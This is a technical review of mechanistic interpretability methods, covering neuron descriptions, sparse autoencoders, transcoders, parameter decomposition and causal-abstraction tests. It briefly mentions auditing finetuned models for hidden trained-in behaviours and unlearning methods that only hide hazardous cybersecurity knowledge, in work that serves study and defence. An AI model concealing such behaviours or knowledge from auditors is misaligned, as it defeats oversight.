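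One study needs 200 neurons and another needs hundreds of thousands because they measure different things. Arora and colleagues' score compares two forms of one verb, so it isn't affected by neurons that help predict that a verb comes next. The other study requires the loss to stay nearly unchanged, so the model must preserve its predictions for every kind of token. Small circuits are therefore evidence that few neurons matter for a narrow question, which is a weaker claim than that few matter at once.

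Even within one task, a circuit that works on average can miss most of the neurons that matter for a single example, as Li and Subramani's neuron circuits did. A list of the circuit's neurons is then a very incomplete explanation of how the model produced any one answer.

### Testing the descriptions

Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron by its role in circuits as well as by the texts that activate it. They trace which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then group similar cases into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. For example, one neuron mainly concerns Colorado but also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Some neurons remained genuinely polysemantic.

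AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given only a description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. That is much better than the results from 2023, but random text is an easy comparison. The description "the American West" could separate passages about Colorado from random ones, even if the neuron did not fire on passages about Utah. Near misses, such as those Utah passages, would better test the description's boundaries.

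A highly accurate judge can also raise many false alarms. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. Among 1,000 ordinary passages, the judge would flag about 50 wrongly and about one correctly.

Two other tests are more demanding. In one, the judge predicted the neuron's activation token by token where it fired strongly. Tigges and colleagues then ablated the neuron and put the predicted activations in its place, which repaired 73% of the damage that the test could have repaired. In the other, a model used the description to write new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which a vague description is unlikely to make possible.

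The choice of text still matters. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, cite earlier evidence that explanations of neurons change with the dataset. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that this dependence is especially serious if the aim is to anticipate unexpected behaviour. testingthewaters calls for tests on nonsense, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, and also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

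This is a good objection to generalising from the 95% figure, but it isn't evidence that the descriptions fail on unusual text. If they do fail there, they would still be useful for ordinary text, but less useful for finding dangerous behaviour that ordinary text doesn't reveal.

### From what activates a neuron to what it adds

Shone and Dunlap avoid part of the problem by describing a neuron's output vector w, which is the same for every text. They interpret it with the J-lens, which estimates how an activation tends to affect the words the model produces. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These have little in common, but the neuron adds "John" for both. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't include the name.

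In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. But even a neuron with a single clear output may serve unrelated purposes. For example, weakening a neuron that adds "John" could affect answers about both software and scripture.

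Facts are harder to assign to single neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable. Similarly, Arora and colleagues studied questions that require identifying a city's state and then that state's capital. They found that small sets of neurons represented the intermediate steps, and that changing these neurons' activations changed the answer.

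An output vector also may not have just one meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards a different task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third. Hewitt looked for these vectors deliberately, so ordinary neurons may rarely behave like this. But the result shows that a neuron's direction is not always enough to predict its effect, which may also depend on how strongly the neuron fires and what other neurons add.

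Neurons can also mix concepts in their weights. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) look at how a neuron's weights align with each word in the model's vocabulary. When a neuron encodes one coherent concept, a few words stand out sharply. They rotate a neuron's weights to find directions with this pattern, treating the neuron as something that may need to be split further.

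### Using neurons without separating them

Neurons can be useful even if the network isn't modular. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions and the J-lens. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. The advantage of using neurons is that they need no further training or labels.

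Comparing a model's neurons before and after finetuning also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into it. Shone and Dunlap conclude that finetuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in earlier training. A neuron's original function can therefore give an auditor a clue to the new behaviour, but ablating the neuron to remove that behaviour may also damage the original function.

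The difference between finding a behaviour and removing it also appears in their study of unlearning, where developers try to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods tested on cybersecurity knowledge seemed to hide it rather than remove it. Neurons helped to show how the methods hid the knowledge, but understanding that mechanism doesn't mean that anyone can remove the knowledge cleanly.

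*Neuron Persona Library* shows that amplifying one neuron's output vector can change who the model says it is. The project pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down, and asked "Who are you?" each time. About 4% of the replies described someone or something other than an AI. When one neuron in layer 7 was pushed up, the model answered, "I am a smallpox virus." The pushes were 0.5 to 1.25 times the typical length of the whole residual stream vector, probably far more than a neuron normally adds. The project used only one prompt, so it can't show whether a neuron that changes the model's stated identity also affects its arithmetic or grammar.

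A claim of modularity needs evidence that other abilities survive when a circuit is removed. Arora and colleagues' completeness score measures whether verb agreement fails without the circuit, but not whether other abilities survive. Csordás and colleagues tested this when they removed the weights for one sum and found that the network could still compute the other. Evidence that neurons are readable and that strong activations account for most of their effect makes such an experiment easier to design, but doesn't predict its result.

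## Splitting activations and weights into learned components

If a network's neurons are poor units for analysis, researchers can train a second model to try to learn better ones. Some methods split a layer's activations into learned directions, and others split the weights into learned pieces. In both cases, the goal is a set of components where only a few matter for any one input.

### Sparse autoencoders

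A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector x from a fixed place in a network and rewrites it as a sum of a few learned directions. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the usual equations:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)  
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The vector f has one entry for each of the autoencoder's hidden units, which researchers call latents. The function σ makes most of these entries zero and the rest positive. Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one latent, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore a weighted sum of the active latents' directions, plus a constant. Training minimises

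loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term, S(f), penalises activity, in the simplest version by summing the activations. λ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Another common version, TopK, keeps only the k largest activations on each input and needs no penalty. A dictionary usually has many more directions than the layer has dimensions, so it has room for features in superposition. Afterwards, a person or a language model describes each latent by looking at the text that activates it most.

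In the network that returns a and b, the hidden vector (4, 2) equals 3·(1, 1) + 1·(1, −1). If a and b were rarely nonzero together, an autoencoder would do best with latents along these two directions (and their opposites, for negative values), because most vectors would then need only one latent. If a and b both followed the same bell curve on every input, any rotated pair of directions would do equally well, because the method relies on sparsity alone to identify the right directions.

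### What the reconstruction leaves out

To see how much an autoencoder misses, researchers put x̂ in place of x and let the network finish its computation. They often report

loss recovered = (loss with x removed − loss with x̂) / (loss with x removed − original loss)

where removing x means replacing it with its average. Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, four of which are shown here.

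| Latents | Active per token | Squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 87.6% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 94.9% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 96.3% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 97.0% |

A dictionary 128 times as large cut the error by only 58%, and the last fourfold increase in size recovered less than one more percentage point of the loss.

The 97% figure makes the result look more complete than it is, because it is measured against a very weak baseline, a model that has lost a whole layer's activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* cites a stricter measure from work on GPT-4. When an autoencoder with 16 million latents replaced one layer's activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

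Some of the error comes from missing features. For example, the dictionary of 1,536 latents has one for the phrase "make sure", while the closest directions in the dictionary of 768 have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it (identical directions have a similarity of 1 and perpendicular ones 0). On text that activates this latent, the smaller autoencoder's error rises by 0.59 and the larger one's by 0.29.

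### Different dictionaries for the same activations

Leask and colleagues tested whether a larger autoencoder dictionary keeps the features of a smaller one and adds those it lacked, as it should if autoencoders find a network's own features. They moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some latents lowered the reconstruction error, so they carried new information. Others raised it because they duplicated existing latents, and were useful only as replacements for them.

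Many of the replacements were narrower versions of an old latent, which researchers call feature splitting. Others combined several old latents, because this lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose an activation is the sum of a "blue" direction and a "square" direction, which are perpendicular and have length 1. Two separate latents would each have an activation of 1, for a total penalty of 2. A single "blue square" latent would have an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, while a larger one might have nine, one for each combination, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

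Leask and colleagues then trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary of 49,152 latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into several pieces, including scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of the pieces picked the original latent from five options 73% of the time. However, the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so large dictionaries may contain much more than combinations of simpler latents.

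Dictionaries of the same size also differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The autoencoders shared just 30% of their features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement between training runs with smaller dictionaries. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2 and counted two features as the same if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The stable features mattered far more for reconstruction and for predicting the next word, even when the researchers removed four times as many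 unstable features to compensate for how rarely they were active. Unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words.

The unstable features were not random, however. Those from one run occupied much the same region of activation space as those from another. To see how this can happen, compare the three ordinary axes of a three-dimensional space with these directions:

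(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3

They are also perpendicular and span the same space, but none has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any axis, so the two sets would share no features under a threshold of 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that autoencoders often differ in this way, learning different axes for the same region. But the region is too large to be a useful part, because its effective dimension is around 60% of the layer's, which is over 450 dimensions for GPT-2.

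When runs disagree, at most one of their dictionaries can be the unique right one, but agreement would not prove that the features are the network's own. A test on artificial data is more direct because the right answer is known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as is likely in real networks, four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when every direction was equally common. An autoencoder can therefore recover nearly all the true directions, but we can't tell from its reconstruction error whether it has.

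### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An autoencoder describes what a layer's activations contain, but not how the network computes them. A transcoder, like the one Turner and colleagues used on their one-layer language model, approximates an MLP's computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to trace circuits through MLPs in GPT-2.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to a whole model with a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one:

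a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))  
ŷ(ℓ) = sum over k ≤ ℓ of W_dec(k→ℓ) · a(k)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) holds the feature activations, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared error of the predictions over all layers, plus a penalty on active features.

Replacing the MLPs with the predictions gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues built replacement models of an 18-layer language model, using up to 10 million features. The largest chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The researchers left out very easy prompts, where the original was at least 80% confident, so the match on ordinary text may be better.

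To study a single prompt, they add each layer's prediction error back in. They also fix the attention patterns (how much each position draws on every other) and the scaling factors at the values the original model used. The features then affect one another linearly, and the effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the weight along all direct paths between them. If a source with activation 2 has a weight of 0.5 to the target, it adds 1 to the target's input. Drawing every such effect as an arrow gives an attribution graph. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", for example, the graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and from there to the answer, "DAG".

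The corrected replacement reproduces the original output exactly only because the errors are added back. This would work with any set of features, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. The errors appear in the graph as nodes with no incoming arrows, so the graph doesn't explain what causes them. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also doesn't show why the model moved information from one position to another. To make a graph readable, Ameisen and colleagues usually remove nine-tenths of its nodes, which reduces the behaviour it explains by about 20%. Even then, hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain.

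A better test is to change a feature in the original model and see whether later features respond as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues found that they generally did, with some deviations.

### Parts that the original network lacks

A transcoder can predict an MLP's output well while computing it differently. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) showed this with a network that returns the absolute value of each entry in its input vector, using two neurons per entry. On varied data, a transcoder learned the same solution. Olah then made one input vector p, with ones in the first three entries and zeros elsewhere, appear in 5% of the data. The transcoder developed a feature that detected p and produced the whole answer.

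The original network handles p with three separate neurons, but the transcoder uses a single feature because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three. Both produce the same output on p, but they respond differently when the input changes. If the first input rises slightly, only the first output rises in the original network, while the transcoder's feature for p raises all three.

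Olah could largely remove the false feature by also training the transcoder to match how the MLP's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. An exact match might not be desirable in a real network, because some of those responses are probably interference from superposition. Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom to depart from the original network than Olah's transcoder did, because their features can write to any later layer. They may reach in one step a result that the original network computes in several.

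### Similar descriptions, different effects

Even when a feature affects the model, the text that activates it may be a poor guide to its effect. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two cross-layer transcoder features that are active when a model answers a question about the colour of grass. Both activate on the word "green" in similar texts and directly promote words related to green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

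The two features differ in which later features they feed into. The one that mattered connects to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The other connects to features for the numerical colour codes that programmers use. When the question was about the code for green, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

Anthropic repeated the comparison with ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely each was to be that one. A score of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and guessing would average 0.5. Given only the texts that activated each feature most, it scored 0.457. Adding the words each feature promotes barely helped (0.446), but also adding the later features it connects to brought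 the score to 0.355. The sample is small and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, but 0.457 is close to guessing, so the standard descriptions gave the model little help in choosing among similar features.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition avoids building a replacement. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, half of them at Goodfire, write each weight matrix W as a sum:

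W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term uvᵀ is a component that measures how much of the incoming activation lies along v and writes that amount along u. The matrix Δ is the remainder, so the components and Δ always add up exactly to the original weight matrix. A matrix can have more components than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

The first matrix of the network that returns a and b splits into two components in this way. One reads a and writes it along (1, 1), and the other reads b and writes it along (1, −1). When b is zero, removing the second component changes nothing.

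A language model has no such obvious split, so training has to find one. Alongside the components, Bushnaq and colleagues train a second network to estimate the importance g of every component at every token position, from 0 to 1. They multiply each component by a number m between g and 1. If g is 1, m must also be 1, so the component stays fully on. If g is 0, m can be anything from 0 to 1, and the output should stay the same whatever m is.

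The training loss has five terms. Two measure how far the output probabilities move when the multipliers change, one using random multipliers and the other using multipliers an adversary picks to do as much damage as possible. The third penalises total importance, the sum of gᵖ for a positive power p, so that few components count as important on each input. The fourth further penalises components that are important on many inputs, since one component might otherwise combine unrelated jobs. The fifth keeps Δ small.

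The multipliers can vary separately because testing only with all the unimportant components off can be misleading. Suppose two components add 5 and −5 to the same score. Removing both changes nothing, so both would be classed as unimportant under that test. Removing only one moves the score by 5, so both have to be classed as important under Bushnaq and colleagues' method. Varying the multipliers separately should also rule out memorised features like the one in Olah's transcoder, because a component invented for a single input would disturb the output on other inputs whenever its multiplier was above zero.

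### Ten thousand components

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 components, of which 9,972 remained in use. On average, 205 of these, or about 2%, had an importance above zero at each token position.

To test the result, they ran the model with different sets of components switched on, leaving out Δ. The last column of the table gives the share of its training compute at which the original model had the same loss as each of these runs.

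| Components | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components fully on | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random multipliers between g and 1 | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only components with g above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The 205 components reproduce much of the model's behaviour, but they leave out most of what the model learned in the last 88% of its training. By this measure they do slightly better than the GPT-4 autoencoder, even though they replace nearly all the weight matrices at once. The comparison is only rough because the two models are so different in size.

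The adversary did much more damage than random changes. The output probabilities moved by 0.83 nats on average after 20 steps of searching for harmful multipliers, and by 40 nats, a complete breakdown, after 320 steps. So the supposedly unimportant components do matter in some combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues want a more robust decomposition, but not a perfectly robust one, because an adversary can also exploit the slight noise that inactive circuits add in superposition. They do not know how much robustness is enough.

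The components did capture one kind of distributed function. Several attention heads in the model's second layer attend to recent tokens, and Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to a pair of components that span the heads. Ablating one of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating other components of the same matrix had little effect. Analysing the model head by head would have shown several heads sharing this function, each with other functions too.

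### A circuit of six or of 150

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues trained importances again, for only that prediction, and found 150 components responsible for it. The strongest path carries information about femaleness from "princess" to the position of "lost". Another path responds to the verb and promotes a pronoun.

When they dropped the random and adversarial tests and searched only for a small set of components that gave the right answer, they found one with six. These six form the same two paths and raise the probability of "her" to 0.895, higher than in the full model. But they are only part of the mechanism. When an adversary could partly restore the other components, the probability fell below 0.0005. The 150-component circuit kept it at 0.443 under the same attack.

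This supports Drori's warning that pruning can find circuits that the full model does not use on their own. The six components show how information about gender reaches the answer, but many of the others are needed to suppress competing predictions, so describing only the six leaves out much of the computation. Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain all 150 components.

Their graphs also share a limit with Ameisen and colleagues' graphs. An arrow gives the strength of one component's influence on another for a particular prompt, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could compute the model's answer from the graph alone.

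The components might still be useful for changing a model. Bushnaq and colleagues edited a component that is active at the start of emoticons, so that the model completed them as surprised faces. A standard finetuning method did better, with fewer side effects, when it had 947 examples. With ten examples, it had fewer side effects on nearby text but more on text in general. The edit needed no training examples, but Bushnaq and colleagues chose emoticons because the model seemed to have components only for them.

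### Parameter components compared with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on their model and replaced all four MLPs with them at once. The parameter components gave a lower loss than the transcoders for the same number of active parts when the transcoders were trained to imitate each MLP separately, as they usually are. This advantage disappeared when the transcoders were trained on the model's final output, as the components had been.

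But the transcoders then depended heavily on their training conditions. Those trained only on the original model's activations raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when they received such activations again, but by 2.9 to 3.5 when their inputs included the errors of earlier transcoders. The parameter components raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in either case. This suggests that the transcoders had learned not just what each MLP does, but partly how to fit a particular set-up.

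Parameter decomposition also seems less prone to feature splitting. The number of components in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the number available rose eightfold, while the transcoders used nearly every feature they had. Bushnaq and colleagues also looked for splitting directly, by counting how many parts of a small decomposition had more than one match in a large one. This was true of 57% of the features for one pair of transcoders and 2.7% of the parameter components. The 2.7% is weak evidence, because few components had even one match in the other decomposition, so few could have had several.

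The components also depend on the random starting point. A component and its closest counterpart in a second run had an average cosine similarity of only 0.28. The average was 0.52 for the directions that components read and 0.48 for those they write, compared with 0.81 for the output directions of ordinary transcoders. So even when two runs produce a similar number of components, the components themselves can differ. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a single correct decomposition exists, and suggest that many could be equally faithful to the network.

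### What the methods would find in a network without parts

A transcoder has wider layers than the MLP it imitates and often a different nonlinear function, so it can perform computations that the MLP cannot. Parameter components avoid this source of false structure because any selection of them is a possible setting of the original network's weights. Bushnaq and colleagues still assume that a network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input. If a network did use them all equally, they write, nobody could split it into separate functional units.

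The multiplying network breaks this assumption, since it needs both squaring units for nearly every pair of numbers. An autoencoder could find sparse features there anyway. The two hidden activations are squares, so they are never negative and lie in one quarter of a plane. A dictionary of 90 directions, spaced one degree apart, has a direction within half a degree of every possible activation. A single latent could then reconstruct any activation vector with an error of less than 1% of the vector's length. Some latents would have a simple description, such as "one number is about twice the other". But the network only squares and subtracts, and no part of it detects such a ratio.

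Parameter decomposition would give a more useful result. Because the network needs both units, an accurate estimate of their importance could not be low. The method would either mark everything as necessary or produce a large error, and an investigator could see either one. Results for a real language model are harder to interpret. The 205 components lose some accuracy and fail against a strong adversary, which could mean that training found the wrong components or that part of the computation does not divide into sparse ones.

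In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran something close to this test on real architectures by training autoencoders on transformers with random weights. These transformers had learned nothing, but in many settings, especially with larger models, the autoencoders' features scored about as well for interpretability as features from trained transformers. This is probably because text is itself sparse, since any given word is rare, and random layers preserve some of that structure. In that case, the features correctly describe the input but not any learned computation.

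Other measurements did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random ones they kept responding to one or a few. *SAEBench* (2025) also reports that autoencoders on a trained model did much better than those on a random one on most tests that use labelled concepts. Part of that gap comes from the activations, since classifiers that read them directly were right 94% of the time with the trained model and 84% with the random one. The random model scored higher on the test that comes closest to measuring whether the features are separate parts, which checks whether removing a few features disrupts one concept and spares others.

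Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model but made the autoencoder partly random. In some versions they fixed its directions or its activation patterns at random values, and in another they let each direction move only a limited distance from a random start. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing facts, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. The version with limited movement could still learn a good deal, because the new part of a direction could be up to 60% as long as the whole. Even so, a high score on these tests is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

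*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* recommends treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. Testing that hypothesis requires a possible result that would count against the unit. An autoencoder's standard scores seldom provide such a result, since they can be high even for a random network. Parameter decomposition can fail visibly, by needing too many components or by breaking when supposedly inactive ones are changed. But these failures test the hypothesis only if researchers decide beforehand how much failure would show that the network does not contain those components.

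## Matching a proposed algorithm to distributed activity

With autoencoders and parameter decomposition, researchers look for parts first and work out their functions afterwards. They can instead start from the function by proposing an algorithm with named variables, then testing whether something inside the network behaves like each variable. A variable can correspond to a direction or a larger subspace, so this approach can work even when no neuron has a single function.

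### Swapping one variable

The test is based on the theory of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing the algorithm's variables has the same effects as making the corresponding changes inside the network. Matching the network's ordinary outputs isn't enough, because different algorithms can produce the same outputs.

Researchers usually test the match by swapping activations between inputs, which they call an interchange intervention or activation patching. They run the network on one input, the source, and record some of its activations. Then they run it on another input, the base, with the recorded activations pasted in. They make the same swap in the algorithm by running it on the base input with one variable set to its value on the source input. If the activations carry that variable, the network and the algorithm should give the same answer.

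Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "p and q", where each input is 0 or 1. It has two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q  
h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise, so its output is always correct.

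One test of whether h₁ carries p uses p = 0 and q = 1 as the base input and p = q = 1 as the source. Replacing the base value of p with the source value in the algorithm gives "true and true", which is true. In the network, h₁ takes its source value of 0.60 and h₂ keeps its base value of 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the network outputs "false" and h₁ fails the test.

But the hidden vector is (p, q) rotated by 20 degrees. If we undo the rotation, swap only the first coordinate and rotate again, we get the hidden vector for p = q = 1, and the network outputs "true". As in the network that returns a and b, the variables are mixed in the neuron basis but separate in a rotated one.

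### Distributed alignment search

In a larger network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns it. The researcher supplies a trained network, a layer to examine, an algorithm, and the number of coordinates to give each variable. If R is the rotation, each swap has three steps:

z(base) = R · h(base) and z(source) = R · h(source)  
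z′ = z(base), with the chosen coordinates taken from z(source)  
h′ = R⁻¹ · z′

The network then finishes its computation from h′. Gradient descent adjusts R, while the network's weights stay fixed, until the network's answers match the algorithm's after the same swaps. This produces a subspace for each variable. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a further subspace for activity irrelevant to the algorithm. A later version of the method, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates each variable needs.

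The score is

interchange intervention accuracy = (swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree) / (all swaps tested)

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the two results. In the first hidden layer, DAS found a rotation that scored 100%, while the best neuron-by-neuron alignment the researchers found scored 73%. In the third layer, DAS did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. These scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the same data that trained the rotation, so they may be slightly too high.

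Another experiment used BERT, a language model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences differed in one word, as in "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and "A man is talking to someone in a car". The proposed algorithm had one variable for whether the differing word in the first sentence implies the one in the second, and another for whether the sentences contain a negation, which reverses the answer. DAS scored 100% in layer 9, with 256 coordinates for each variable. The closest alignment with individual neurons scored 51%.

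Despite the perfect score, BERT's subspace for the relation between the words seems to store the two words themselves, and later layers could still be comparing them. Geiger and colleagues trained a second rotation to split that subspace into one piece for each word, and it scored 98%. When they looked for the identity of the first object in the equality network's subspace, the score was about 50%, so that network had apparently computed the relation and discarded the objects' identities.

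### A swap that opens an unused route

Intervening on a learned subspace can also change the answer in the expected way even when the subspace doesn't carry the variable at all. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion.

Suppose a layer's activation on input x is h = (x, 0), and only the second coordinate can affect the output. Because that coordinate is zero on every real input, the layer contributes nothing to the answer, even though its first coordinate tracks the input.

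To swap along a single direction v of length 1, researchers use

h′ = h(base) + (v · h(source) − v · h(base)) · v

Let v be (1, 1)/√2, and swap from x = 1 into x = 0. The source activation (1, 0) has a component of 1/√2 along v, and the base activation (0, 0) has none. The result is

h′ = (0, 0) + (1/√2) · (1, 1)/√2 = (0.5, 0.5)

The second coordinate has risen from 0 to 0.5, so the output changes. But swapping the whole layer, which gives (1, 0), does not change the output, and neither does swapping either coordinate alone. Swapping along the diagonal direction takes the difference between the inputs in the disconnected coordinate and writes half of it into the dormant one, giving (0.5, 0.5), which no real input produces.

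Makelov and colleagues add a third unit that carries the signal, so h = (x, 0, x) and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from x = 5 into x = 1 gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 5. Swapping h₃ instead also gives 5, so a researcher who looked only at outputs could not tell the two directions apart.

They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2's name-completing circuit, which uses a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier work had traced this signal to attention heads in layers 7 and 8 and found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8. But DAS found a direction in that MLP's activations that seemed to carry the signal. The table shows how much each swap reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one, on average. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name tends to win.

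| What Makelov and colleagues swapped | Reduction in the lead | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the MLP's activations | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream at that point | 123.6% | 54.8% |

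The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of its activation space cannot affect anything later. The MLP direction lost most of its effect when the part in this disconnected space was removed, and swapping all the MLP's activations did not produce the effect either. The residual stream direction passed both checks. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name-moving heads are most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

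Makelov and colleagues expect such illusions to be common, because one can arise wherever a signal passes an MLP on its way between two other components. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a stronger direction of this kind. They recommend running DAS on the residual stream, which collects the output of all earlier layers at a given token, and then checking which components write to the direction DAS finds and which read from it.

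### A dispute over what counts as an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that these directions are facts about distributed representations, not illusions. Their main objection is that Makelov and colleagues' test can reject a correct direction. In the three-unit network, the correct direction is (0, 0, 1), which carries the signal. It is the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). If we drop the disconnected part and swap from x = 5 into x = 1 along the rest, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction would count as an illusion under this test.

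The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the swap formula requires, gives an output of 5, so the correct direction passes. But the illusory direction then passes too, because the useful part of both lies along (0, 2, 1). The test therefore can't separate the two directions in this network, whether or not the shortened direction is rescaled. GPT-2's MLP writes to hundreds of dimensions, so the useful parts of two directions need not coincide there.

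Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. Swapping along the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they would treat as a failure to find the variable. A large reduction in the right name's lead over the wrong one can be misleading, since a fall in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the lead without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components of a circuit often contribute to one signal, and that three contributions of this size would be enough to change the answer.

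The MLP direction would not have misled a researcher who relied on interchange accuracy. The risk was greater in a second experiment, where Makelov and colleagues found MLP directions whose swaps often changed the model's answer, for example from Paris to Rome for the location of the Eiffel Tower. These swaps also stopped working without the disconnected part. But Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that the matching algorithm is then just "return the source's answer", which fits any model that returns answers, and that the direction probably would not work for other facts.

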